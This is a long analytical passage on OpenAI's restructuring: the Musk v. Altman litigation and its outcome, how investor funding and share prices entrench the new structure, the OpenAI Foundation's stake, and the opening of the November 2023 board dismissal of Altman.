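Making the safeguard permanent would waste this opportunity just as removing it at once would. Option value therefore supports structures that are slow to change and counts against permanent ones. It also depends on the company learning something during the delay. If the company spent the year and the 5 but learned nothing, it would still face a choice worth 8, leaving it with 3 after subtracting the 5.

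The company may not wait even when waiting is best for everyone, because others would bear most of the harm. Suppose it receives the whole gain of 20 but would suffer only 10 of the 100 in damage. For the company, removing the safeguard today is worth:

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17

Waiting is still worth only 13 to the company, so it removes the safeguard now. Kydland and Prescott's problem then returns, because the company can sincerely promise to wait but prefer not to when the decision arrives. A veto could go to trustees who own no shares and so have no financial reason to hurry. During the year of waiting, they would still need evidence about whether the safeguard works, and most of it would come from the company.

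## Could a court still have undone OpenAI's restructuring?

Elon Musk asked a federal judge to intervene in OpenAI's restructuring twice, once before the deal closed and once after. She refused the first request, and the second failed when a jury found that he had sued too late. People who want decisions made before closing can cite the case as proof that a court is little use afterwards, but those who think courts can undo completed deals can answer that the judge never ruled on whether to undo this one, and that Musk's own choices had a lot to do with that.

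### The request for an injunction

Musk sued in August 2024, and the case went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California. By November the complaint had grown to 26 claims, and Musk had added as plaintiffs Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, and xAI, his AI company and a competitor of OpenAI. The defendants included OpenAI, Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman, and Microsoft. On 29 November the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction. At the time, OpenAI still planned to take control of the business away from the nonprofit.

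A claimant who wants a preliminary injunction normally has to establish four things:

- The claimant will probably win at trial.
- Without the order, the claimant will probably suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later ruling can't put right.
- The balance of hardship between the two sides favours the claimant.
- The order would serve the public interest.

Federal courts in California also accept a sliding scale. A claimant who raises only "serious questions" about the merits can still get an injunction if the balance of hardships tips sharply in their favour and they meet the requirements on irreparable harm and the public interest.

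Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction on 4 March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the claim about OpenAI's conversion depended on whether Musk's donations of more than $44 million had created a charitable trust or an enforceable contract. No contract or gift document set out any terms, so Musk relied on emails. In September 2017 he had told the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" OpenAI produced evidence that Musk had himself considered turning it into a for-profit company. The judge found the emails highly suggestive but not enough, and called Musk's chance of success "a toss-up".

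She then found that, if a trust existed, the other three requirements all favoured Musk. OpenAI's founding certificates stated that it was not organised for anyone's private gain, so preventing a breach would serve the public. Altman and Brockman had disclaimed any intention of enriching themselves, so she saw nothing unfair in preserving OpenAI's corporate form for a short time. She also agreed that irreparable harm occurs when the public's money, here the tax deductions that donors receive, pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a business. But without a trust there was nothing to breach, so these three requirements depended on the one that Musk had failed to meet.

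A different judge might have granted a short injunction on the same evidence. A toss-up sounds very much like a serious question, and Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the hardships would "certainly tip" towards the plaintiffs if OpenAI had breached a trust. She described the sliding scale but didn't apply it separately to this claim.

The choice of test matters most when the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose that allowing an unlawful conversion would cost the public 100, because nobody would reverse it later, while delaying a lawful one until an early trial would cost OpenAI 20. If each side is equally likely to be right, the expected cost of refusing the injunction is:

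0.5 × 100 = 50

The expected cost of granting it is:

0.5 × 20 = 10

On these numbers, a judge who only compared the expected harm to each side would grant the injunction if Musk had at least about a 17% chance of winning. Courts require more than that because an injunction gives claimants much of what they want before anyone has tested their evidence. Otherwise a competitor with a weak claim could delay a lawful deal by describing the possible harm as enormous.

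On 10 February 2025, the week after the hearing, Musk offered about $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets on behalf of a group of buyers. His lawyers called the offer irrelevant to the injunction. The judge didn't need to consider it, but she noted that it undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

The judge also refused three other orders the plaintiffs had asked for. xAI accused OpenAI and Microsoft of pressing investors not to fund competitors, but its main evidence was three newspaper articles. The plaintiffs also objected to links between the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft, but the two people involved had left their OpenAI positions months earlier. The request about self-dealing failed because neither Musk nor Zilis had the right to bring that claim.

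Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction but offered to hold a trial on the conversion in the autumn of 2025, possibly together with the related contract claims. She thought the full case was unlikely to be ready before 2027 or 2028, so the rest of it would have to wait. Her offer gave Musk a chance to get a full decision on the conversion before any deal closed.

### Who could sue on the charity's behalf

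On the charitable trust claim, the judge treated Musk as a settlor, someone who puts property into a trust. Settlors have less room to enforce a charitable trust under older authority, but she followed what she called the modern trend and found his standing sufficient for that motion. Few donors succeed even at this stage in a state that has no statute letting them sue over their gifts.

The rules on self-dealing were stricter. California's attorney general can sue over a transaction in which a charity's director has a material financial interest. The charity, its members, its directors and its officers can also sue, as can a relator (a private person whom the attorney general has authorised to sue), but only if the attorney general is a party to the case. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and Zilis in 2023. They asked for relator status and received no answer. They also asked the attorney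 general, Rob Bonta, to join them as a plaintiff, and named him as a defendant when he didn't respond. In April 2025 his office declined to join the suit.

The following month, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's remaining derivative claims. In a derivative claim, a person sues over an injury to an organisation, and any proceeds go to that organisation. The table shows how Musk's standing varied with what he asked for.

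| What Musk sought | Who can ask for it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A remedy for breach of charitable trust | Among others, someone with an interest in the charity's assets | The judge accepted Musk as a settlor in March 2025 |
| A remedy for self-dealing | The attorney general, or certain insiders and relators if the attorney general is a party | She dismissed the claim in March 2025 |
| Recovery on the nonprofit's behalf for breach of fiduciary duty | Someone entitled to represent the nonprofit | She dismissed the claims in May 2025 |
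| Removal of a director | A director, enough of the members, or the attorney general, according to OpenAI | The case ended without a ruling |

Musk could therefore complain that OpenAI had misused his own gifts, but he couldn't act as the nonprofit's representative. This distinction caused him more trouble a year later, when he changed what he was asking for.

### From the refusal to the closing

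On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. In September it disclosed the outline of the recapitalization, which still needed clearance from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The deal closed on 28 October. The judge had offered to hold the trial that autumn, but it began on 27 April 2026, six months after the deal closed.

Musk had at least four weeks between the September disclosure and the closing. In its response to his later request to unwind the restructuring, OpenAI (2026) pointed out that he didn't ask for an injunction during that time. He also didn't amend his complaint after the closing to ask the court to cancel the deal.

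A new request for an injunction would have been hard to win. Musk could no longer object that the nonprofit would lose control, which had alarmed people most about the earlier plan. By late October he also could no longer argue, as he had in the earlier dispute, that the judge should stop the conversion because OpenAI lacked proper approval from the attorneys general. But he had had months to collect more evidence, and the judge had already written that she saw nothing unfair in a short delay. A refusal would at least have shown how she viewed the deal OpenAI completed.

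### The request to unwind the deal

On 16 January 2026 Musk told the court what he wanted if he won. The only specific remedy he named was a payment of more than $100 billion from the nonprofit. His expert, Paul Wazzan, had calculated the amount by multiplying the value of OpenAI's business by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the fraction of the nonprofit's value that he attributed to Musk's contributions. For example, if the business were worth $500 billion, the nonprofit owned 26% of it, and Musk's contributions accounted for half of the nonprofit's value, Musk would receive $65 billion.

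This was an odd remedy for a suit about protecting a charity, because the charity would have paid for it. Wazzan agreed in his deposition that part of the charity's economic interest would pass to Musk. Musk also planned to seek an injunction and other relief after the trial, according to the January notice, which gave no details.

At a hearing on 13 March, the judge asked Musk's lawyer whether he wanted the same remedy on all four of his remaining claims against OpenAI, and the lawyer said yes. Musk's side also wanted to exclude documents about the attorneys general's review. His lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, told the judge that the attorneys general's role had "nothing to do with the issues in the case". Musk's own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, had testified that he was concerned about earlier restructurings, not the 2025 deal.

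On 7 April, less than three weeks before the trial, Musk changed course. Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies*, gave up any payment to himself and asked for five orders:

- The nonprofit and the business would have to honour OpenAI's founding commitments to safety and open research, under the court's continuing supervision.
- Altman would lose his seat on the nonprofit's board, and he and Brockman would lose their positions as officers of the business.
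- Both men would hand over to the nonprofit the shares and other benefits they had gained from the for-profit business.
- Microsoft and others would give the nonprofit whatever they had improperly gained at its expense.
- The court would unwind the conversion and restructuring and make OpenAI operate as a charity again.

Musk called the last order the most fundamental. It would have gone much further than cancelling the October recapitalization, which would only have brought back the capped-profit company OpenAI created in 2019, with its outside investors and limits on their returns. To restore the charity of 2015, the court would also have had to undo the 2019 arrangement and deal with everyone who had invested under it. Musk didn't offer the judge a smaller option, such as restoring the profit caps while leaving the rest of the deal in place.

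His lawyers cited the Supreme Court's *American Stores* ruling and the cases in which courts broke up the St. Luke's and JELD-WEN mergers. But all three cases were brought under the Clayton Act after one business had acquired another, whereas OpenAI had reorganised itself.

The notice also cited two California cases that led to the removal of a charity's directors, but OpenAI replied that the attorney general had brought both. Musk's best legal support was probably section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, which lets a claimant with standing "enjoin, correct, obtain damages for or to otherwise remedy" a breach of charitable trust. The wording is broad enough to cover unwinding a deal, but in the charity cases he cited, no court had used it to reverse a restructuring that attorneys general had already cleared.

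### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI's lawyers responded on 10 April, arguing that Musk had changed his case completely and that nobody had gathered evidence on the new remedies. Either side would have struggled to prepare for a different trial in seventeen days.

Their objection about delay was strong. Musk knew in September what the deal involved but waited until the following April to ask the court to undo it. Judges have little sympathy for a claimant who could have raised the problem when it was still easy to fix.

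OpenAI also argued that Musk had no standing to recover money for the nonprofit, since the judge had already dismissed his derivative claims. If so, he could seek money only for himself, which would damage the charity. Musk could have replied that when a settlor enforces a trust, the obvious remedy is to return property to it. The judge had accepted him as a settlor, but the case ended before she decided whether that entitled him to such a remedy.

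OpenAI also relied heavily on the attorneys general, who had reviewed its plans for more than a year and negotiated changes. They had only declined to oppose the resulting deal, though OpenAI's lawyers described this as approval, and no court had ruled that the deal was lawful. Still, a judge would need a good reason to cancel it at a private claimant's request after two public officials had examined it and decided not to oppose it.

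The argument about reliance was the least developed of the four. OpenAI's lawyers said unwinding would upset "numerous parties and counterparties who have ordered their affairs" around the deal, but they didn't name any or quantify the disruption. Anyone who invested after August 2024 could have known about Musk's suit. But he didn't ask the court to cancel the recapitalization until April 2026, so investors had some reason to think it was safe.

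Gonzalez Rogers heard the dispute on 17 April. She criticised both sides for changing their positions and doubted whether she had the authority to grant what Musk wanted (Atkins, 2026, *'Constantly Shifting'*). After the hearing, it was still unclear whether he could seek the expanded remedies (Swift and Miller, 2026, *As OpenAI trial looms, Musk's new proposed remedies draw US judge's skepticism*). Her doubts suggest that the request was in trouble, but she did not rule that a court can't unwind such a deal.

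### The verdict

Musk's fraud claims did not reach the jury. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* lists the two that remained as breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that it would be unfair to keep). Nine jurors heard three weeks of evidence, but their role was only to advise the judge. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* calls this an uncommon practice that gives judges a "reality check" in divisive cases.

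On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued after the statute of limitations expired. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support the finding (The Ringer, 2026).

One claim had a two-year time limit and the other had a three-year limit. Musk sued in August 2024, so claims that arose before August 2021 were too old under either limit. The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI set out to prove that any harm he complained of had happened before 2021. OpenAI had created its capped-profit arm in 2019, and its lawyers argued that Musk had known the company never promised to remain a nonprofit forever.

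The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, The Decoder reports, so they didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. That question, which Gonzalez Rogers had called a toss-up fourteen months earlier, remained open. Lawyers for both sides had begun arguing about remedies while the jury was deliberating, according to photo captions published by Snappr (2026), but the verdict made those arguments moot.

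Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). His odds would be poor. Law professor Shubha Ghosh, quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said that losing parties can appeal on this ground only in very rare circumstances, because a time limit is usually a clear rule. Musk would also have to overcome a finding of fact that both the jury and the judge reached.

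### Did the closing make it too late?

Musk seems never to have had a good time to challenge the restructuring in court. In March 2025 he had too little evidence for an injunction. By April 2026 he had more, but OpenAI could reply that the deal had closed and that other people depended on it. If most cases follow this pattern, a court's power to undo a restructuring is of very little use.

But Musk lost because the jury found that he had missed the deadline to sue, not because the deal had closed. He sued in August 2024, more than a year before the closing. An injunction in March 2025 would have delayed the restructuring until the trial, where the same finding would have ended the injunction. Musk would probably have lost the early trial too, since OpenAI could have raised the same defence.

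The recapitalization was less than seven months old at the time of the verdict. Neither a two-year nor a three-year time limit could have barred a new claim that it breached the charity's purpose, unless the court treated it as a continuation of what OpenAI had done in 2019. Musk never amended his complaint to add such a claim. He based his case on the older events, for which the time limits were a problem, and brought up the recapitalization only when he listed the remedies he wanted.

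Acting too early is the more serious problem. A claimant who must prove what people promised in private emails may need months of document requests and testimony, but a judge must rule on an injunction before most of that has happened. An expedited trial is a sensible answer only if the company waits for the result. Without an injunction, OpenAI was free to complete the restructuring at any time, even mid-trial. A short order barring it from doing so until the verdict, or a promise by OpenAI to wait, would have solved this.

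### Would a better claimant have won?

Musk was unusually ill-suited to bring this case. He ran a competitor and had tried to buy the assets he wanted the charity to keep. His 26 claims would have taken years to try together. For almost three months in 2026, his main demand was a payment to himself of more than $100 billion. OpenAI argued that he had sued because he couldn't control the company, and its lawyers could cite plenty of his own conduct to support that.

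A more sympathetic donor would have avoided some of these problems but faced others. Most donors have no emails from Altman about the nonprofit structure, so their claim that a trust existed would have been weaker than Musk's. They would also have had to sue sooner. A donor who sued in 2020 would have met the time limits easily, but harm would have been hard to show because OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit was still in charge and that investors' profits were capped.

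Former employees had even less power to challenge the restructuring. Twelve of them filed a brief in April 2025 arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots, but they weren't parties to the case, so they could only give the judge their opinion.

The attorney general of California or Delaware would have been in a much better position than Musk. Either could have relied on OpenAI's founding certificates, which limit it to charitable purposes regardless of what anyone told Musk. Neither would have had his trouble with standing or needed to prove that his gifts had created a trust, the question on which he lost the injunction. They would still have had to show that the deal violated OpenAI's charitable purpose, which is not obvious, since the nonprofit kept control of the business and a quarter of its shares.

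A better claimant might well have won an injunction before closing, but no one with a clear right to challenge the deal wanted to sue. Public officials were the only realistic candidates, and they chose to negotiate. A serving director could also have sued, but the board had approved the recapitalization unanimously.

### What could still settle the question

If the Ninth Circuit ruled that Musk sued too late, the courts' power to unwind the restructuring would remain untested. If it ruled for him, it would probably send the case back to Oakland, where he would have to prove a breach before the judge considered any remedy. By then the deal could be several years old and the company might have public shareholders, so OpenAI's argument about reliance would be much stronger than it was in April 2026. Musk would still need permission to make the recapitalization part of his case.

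The other lawsuit Musk's companies brought against OpenAI won't help undo the restructuring, because the nonprofit's rights over the business are not at issue in it. The suit accuses OpenAI and Apple of conspiring to monopolise the market for AI chatbots and goes to a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). Apple settled its part in September 2026.

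A suit by an attorney general would be the best test, because the court could not avoid the main question by citing a donor's lack of standing or missing paperwork. A ruling that found a breach but awarded only money would support the view that completed deals should stand. If the judge instead restored the profit caps or changed who controls the votes, that would show that a court can reverse this kind of restructuring without dividing the company. OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the nonprofit remains under the jurisdiction of the attorneys general. But an attorney general who sued over the recapitalization itself would have to explain why the same office had let it close.

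## How far do investors' money and share prices fix a structure?

OpenAI argued in court that many people had arranged their affairs around its restructuring, but it didn't name them. Its funding rounds show who some of them are and roughly what they could lose.

People who want completed deals to stand think courts must respect this kind of reliance. Critics reply that a company can create that reliance by selling shares on the promise of a change before anyone has tested whether the change is lawful. OpenAI's funding history gives some support to both views.

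### Funding terms from 2019 to 2026

The documents for OpenAI's capped-profit arm warned early investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, quotes other parts of the warning. They said that OpenAI's duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit, that it might never make one, and that it could spend all its cash on research without owing investors anything. Microsoft still invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

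In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Reporters wrote at the time that the new investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't convert its for-profit arm within two years. The nonprofit's board was still considering whether to restructure and didn't announce a plan until December.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, led the next round in March 2025, which was for up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. Tong reports in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that OpenAI had to complete its restructuring by the end of the year to secure the $40 billion. According to SoftBank's announcement, it could reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI missed the deadline, so half the money depended on the restructuring.

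OpenAI completed the recapitalization two months before that deadline. Fortune (2025) valued Microsoft's 27% stake at about $135 billion, which implies the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

On 31 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it had closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. It described the $122 billion as committed capital, so investors may not have paid all of it yet. Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank promised $30 billion each, which together make up 90% of the round.

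OpenAI's latest funding round has gone less well. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but later lowered these figures to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion. HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion by early November. The round was still open on 2 December, when Kitson described investors' doubts about the price.

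### How funding terms make a change stick

When investors make funding conditional on a change, it becomes more expensive for a board to refuse the change, though the cost is usually smaller than the headline figure. If SoftBank had withheld $20 billion, OpenAI would have kept the shares it was going to sell for that money and could have offered them to another investor at a lower price.

For example, selling $20 billion of shares at a valuation of $300 billion means giving up 6.7% of the company. If the only other buyers had valued OpenAI at $225 billion, it would have had to give up 8.9%. The difference is 2.2% of the company, or about $7 billion at the $300 billion valuation. The cost would have been much higher if there had been no other buyers and OpenAI had been forced to cancel a large order for computing.

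A right to repayment puts more pressure on a board, because the company may already have spent the money on chips and salaries. OpenAI would have had to find up to $6.6 billion to repay its October 2024 investors, and it would have had to explain to new investors why the old ones were leaving.

After a deal closes, share prices become the main obstacle to undoing it. Suppose an early investor owns a share with capped returns, worth $80. The company removes the cap and the price rises to $100. If a court restores the cap the next day, the investor loses the $20 it gained the day before. But if the investor has already sold the share to a pension fund for $100, the fund loses $20 of its members' money and the investor keeps the gain.

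Valuation lock-in is the pressure to keep a structure because people have set share prices, pay and contracts based on it. The pressure grows each time someone buys a share, even if the structural change that raised the price was wrong.

The same percentage loss can therefore affect shareholders very differently. Nobody knows how far OpenAI's value would fall if a court restored the profit caps, but suppose it fell 20%. Microsoft's stake, worth $135 billion when the recapitalization closed, would drop to $108 billion, still more than eight times what Microsoft had invested. The investors who committed $122 billion in March 2026 would lose about $24 billion of their own money. A court that took reliance seriously would have good reason to treat Microsoft and these investors differently.

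### Who has relied on the recapitalization?

OpenAI's employees probably have the strongest claim to sympathy. They accept shares as part of their pay, often turning down other jobs to do so, and they can't spread their risk as a large fund can. In its letter to the attorney general, OpenAI complained that the old structure didn't give employees ordinary, easily understood shares. Employees can also defend their shares by threatening to leave, as they did when the board dismissed Altman in 2023.

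Ordinary investors now have money in OpenAI too. The March 2026 round included more than $3 billion from individuals who bought through banks, and OpenAI announced that several exchange-traded funds, which anyone with a brokerage account can buy, would hold its shares. The University of California's investment office also took part. Individuals supplied only about 2.5% of the round, but a judge may find it much harder to impose a loss on them than on Amazon. According to Dina, OpenAI also plans to let wealthy individuals buy into the latest round at the same $1.25 trillion valuation.

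Selling shares to individuals makes OpenAI's structure harder to reverse, whether or not it sold them for that purpose. The company needs so much money that it had an obvious reason to raise some from individuals too.

Lenders have relied on the new structure much less. A group of at least eleven banks has agreed to lend OpenAI up to about $4.7 billion, but OpenAI hadn't borrowed any of it when the March round closed. Banks also care mainly about getting their loans back, and they gain nothing directly from removing the limit on shareholders' returns.

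Restoring the profit caps wouldn't change what OpenAI owes its computing suppliers, but the suppliers could still suffer if the change frightened investors away. Tom's Hardware puts OpenAI's long-term infrastructure commitments at $1.15 trillion, and OpenAI can't yet pay those bills from its own income. Kitson reports a quarterly operating loss of around $13.5 billion and a constant need for new capital.

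Even so, $1.15 trillion is a poor measure of reliance. Critics cited by Kitson have questioned how reliable OpenAI's non-binding spending commitments are. A supplier that relies on a non-binding promise takes a commercial risk, and it has a weak case for asking a court to preserve OpenAI's structure for its benefit. Some suppliers are also shareholders. Nvidia sells OpenAI chips and Amazon sells it computing, so both could weigh the risks of investing against the sales they expected to gain.

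Other companies' share prices also depend on OpenAI. In June 2026, a report that it might delay its listing hurt SoftBank and the banks (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). An order cancelling the recapitalization would presumably hurt them more. But people who buy SoftBank's shares take on the risk of anything that might go wrong at OpenAI, including a lawsuit.

A public listing would add far more shareholders, most of whom would know little about the dispute. That would strengthen OpenAI's position both in practice and in law, since Delaware courts are less willing to grant rescission when shares are publicly held. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported that Altman called September 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public". The delay gives anyone who wants to challenge the restructuring a few more months before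 the company lists.

### What the nonprofit would put at risk

The OpenAI Foundation is one of the largest shareholders in the business it controls. Its directors could try to restore the profit caps, but they would have to consider the effect on the foundation's own wealth.

At the recapitalization, the foundation held about 26% of a company worth $500 billion, a stake worth about $130 billion. It also received a right to more shares if the company's value reached a certain milestone. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which valued its shares at $140.2 billion and its rights to more shares at $26.8 billion on 31 December 2025.

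The March 2026 round reduced the foundation's percentage because OpenAI issued new shares to the new investors. They received 122/852 of the company, or 14.3%, and everyone else's percentage shrank by that proportion:

26% × (1 − 122/852) = 22.3%

The foundation therefore owned a smaller part of a much more valuable company. If OpenAI completes the latest round on its current terms, the new investors will receive another 1.6%. The table leaves out the foundation's rights to further shares.

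| Date | Value of OpenAI | Foundation's stake | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | 22.3% | $190 billion |
| Latest round, if completed at $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | 21.9% | $274 billion |

These estimates assume that the foundation neither bought nor sold shares, that investors pay everything they have promised, and that OpenAI issued no other new shares. New shares for employees would lower the foundation's percentage somewhat but wouldn't reduce its voting control through Class N stock.

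If restoring the caps reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation would lose about $19 billion at the March valuation and $27 billion at the proposed one. The $27 billion loss would exceed the $25 billion that Taylor said the foundation would initially commit to health research and to protecting society from the risks of AI. It would also be 27 times the $1 billion in grants that the foundation pledged in March 2026 to make over the following year (Fortune, 2026).

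The foundation has almost no assets besides its stake in OpenAI. It started 2025 with about $14 million on hand, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out that much of its wealth is this stake rather than cash it can give away. The directors who are supposed to restrain the business when necessary therefore also run a charity whose future grants depend on the business's share price.

The foundation could reduce this conflict by selling some of its shares and investing the money elsewhere. It would keep its Class N votes, and a fall in OpenAI's value would hurt its grants less. But a large sale might lower the share price, and the foundation would give up part of any later gain.

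These sums also count only what the foundation would lose. Restoring the caps would also give it back the right to everything above them.

Suppose the caps allowed the other holders to take a total of $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $2 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $1 trillion under the caps but only $440 billion with a 22% stake. If OpenAI paid out just $1 trillion, the nonprofit would receive nothing under the caps and $220 billion with the stake. The two arrangements pay the same when:

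Total − $1 trillion = 22% of total

The break-even point in this example is about $1.28 trillion. It would be lower in practice because the nonprofit also held a capped stake of its own. But the example assumes that OpenAI would do equally well with caps, and investors might put in less money if their returns were limited.

A reversal could therefore make the nonprofit richer if OpenAI becomes extremely profitable and poorer if it doesn't. Directors who want reliable grants would prefer the current stake, while those who mainly want the public to share in an enormous success might prefer the caps. OpenAI's mission gives them some reason to take the second view, because their legal duty is to that mission and a larger endowment is only one way to serve it.

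A fall of 10% also isn't unusual for a company like this. Between September and late October 2026, OpenAI cut its own asking price by $150 billion, or nearly 11%, without changing its structure. That lowered the implied value of the foundation's shares by about $33 billion. Nobody had paid the higher price, so this is a weaker comparison than a fall in a traded share. Still, it suggests that a modest loss from restoring the caps would be within the range that OpenAI's investors already have to tolerate.

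### Did investors know what they were buying?

Critics of the reliance argument say that large investors understood the dispute and could have asked for a lower price. The dates mostly support them. In April 2025 Tong reported that a jury trial of Musk's suit would begin the following spring, and the $122 billion round closed 27 days before the trial started. Musk did not ask the court to undo the recapitalization itself until a week after the round closed, but the investors' lawyers almost certainly knew that he might.

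It is hard to tell whether the investors asked for a lower price. An investor who saw a 5% chance that a court would reduce OpenAI's value by 20% should have wanted a discount of only 1%. On $122 billion, that is about $1.2 billion, which is far too little to detect in a valuation as uncertain as OpenAI's.

If the investors did pay less because the deal might be changed, they have already been compensated for that risk. A court that then refuses to change the deal because they relied on it compensates them again by removing the risk.

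Investors can reply that they asked for little or no discount because courts so rarely undo completed deals. That is an honest account of how they priced the shares, but it makes the argument circular, because investors relied on the deal expecting courts to protect them, and that reliance is the courts' reason for protecting them. A court could end the circularity by announcing that informed investors will get less protection in future. Applying the new rule to people who had bought under the old one would be harsher.

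Investors in the latest round have a better case for protection than those who invested in March. By autumn 2026 a judge had dismissed Musk's claims, which gave them stronger grounds to think the structure was safe, although Musk had said he would appeal. Employees and small investors also deserve more protection than Amazon or SoftBank, because they had less information and little power to negotiate. A court can take reliance into account by asking what each group knew and whether money could make up for its loss.

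OpenAI itself has the weakest claim that funding terms forced it to restructure. It agreed to tie its funding to a restructuring while its board was still considering whether to restructure. A company that accepts such terms can't convincingly present them later as an outside constraint, unless it had no better offer.

### Could OpenAI have raised the money otherwise?

OpenAI says it had no better offer from investors. In a letter to California's attorney general, its lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the company's structure, and that those who did invest had made their funding conditional on changing it. The lawyers argued that the old structure put OpenAI at a disadvantage against ordinary companies. Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion that year on its AI models, Google had committed $75 billion, and Musk's xAI had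 raised more than $12 billion. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI fell behind, companies without a charitable mission would decide how AGI developed.

The argument is plausible, because a board that refused every condition might have kept a perfect structure while its laboratory became irrelevant. OpenAI had concluded in 2018 that donations could never pay for the computing it needed, and its costs had grown enormously since then. GPT-3, the text generator it released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing to develop as the first GPT model two years earlier.

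But the lawyers were writing to an official who could oppose the restructuring, so they had a strong reason to stress how necessary it was. They didn't name the investors who had declined or estimate how much money OpenAI had lost.

Later events cast doubt on part of the argument. Tong reported that in April 2025 OpenAI was still arguing that it had to end the nonprofit's control to raise money. OpenAI dropped that plan in May, but SoftBank remained an investor, and less than a year later OpenAI raised three times as much as in the round that had supposedly depended on the change. Either investors had never needed the nonprofit to give up control, or they decided they were willing to invest without that change.

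This doesn't prove that removing the profit caps was also unnecessary. Removing them may have persuaded investors to accept the nonprofit's control, since a shareholder can tolerate having little say if the possible return is unlimited. But OpenAI's revenue and investors' enthusiasm for AI had grown by March 2026, so some might have accepted caps by then, though nobody offered them that choice.

OpenAI's latest funding round is evidence that investors care about more than structure. OpenAI had removed the caps on investors' returns a year earlier, yet in October it had less than half of the $30 billion it first wanted, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Dina. Investors were worried about its losses and its price. Meanwhile, Anthropic completed what Kitson describes as the largest flotation in history, with a structure that gives public shareholders very little control. But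 Anthropic doesn't cap their returns, so its success supports keeping mission control more than it supports restoring caps.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The investment agreements would be the most useful evidence. If the March 2026 investors negotiated a right to repayment or extra shares in case someone reverses the recapitalization, they saw the risk and protected themselves. A court would then have less reason to protect them, but reversal would cost the company more. If the agreements don't cover reversal, that would suggest the investors thought it too unlikely to negotiate over. In a public share offering, OpenAI would have to tell buyers about its main risks, and that could reveal some of these terms.

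Investors sometimes trade shares in private companies, so OpenAI's share price around the verdict of 18 May 2026 could also help show whether they took the threat of unwinding seriously. If they did, the price should have risen when the judge dismissed the case. A small rise would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that investors expected Musk to lose or that they thought unwinding would do little harm.

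The best test would be for a company to sell two kinds of shares, identical except that, for five years, a named authority could restore a cap on the returns from one of them. The difference in price would show how much investors pay to rule out a restored cap. If the shares that could be capped sold for 3% less, a company raising $122 billion would give up about $3.7 billion to keep the option of restoring the cap. If hardly anyone bought those shares at any reasonable price, OpenAI's claim that it had no alternative would look much stronger.

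## Can a board remove an established chief executive?

A successful chief executive can be as hard to replace as a structure that investors have paid for. The board keeps its legal power to dismiss him, but staff, customers and lenders come to depend on his staying. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Five days later he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Some people conclude that a board's formal power over a leader stops working in practice once he succeeds, while others think that this board had real power and used it badly.

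### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the nonprofit's directors remove any director in writing, without a meeting or a warning. Three of the six directors ran the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Three more directors had left earlier that year, which reduced the votes needed for a majority from five to four.

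On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026).

The board told Altman of his removal at about noon on Friday, minutes before it took effect. OpenAI (2023) publicly gave one reason, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and no examples. It also announced that Brockman would step down as board chair but keep his job. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned within hours. Microsoft reportedly learned of the decision about a minute before the public did. It responded calmly at first, saying in a statement that it "remains committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023).

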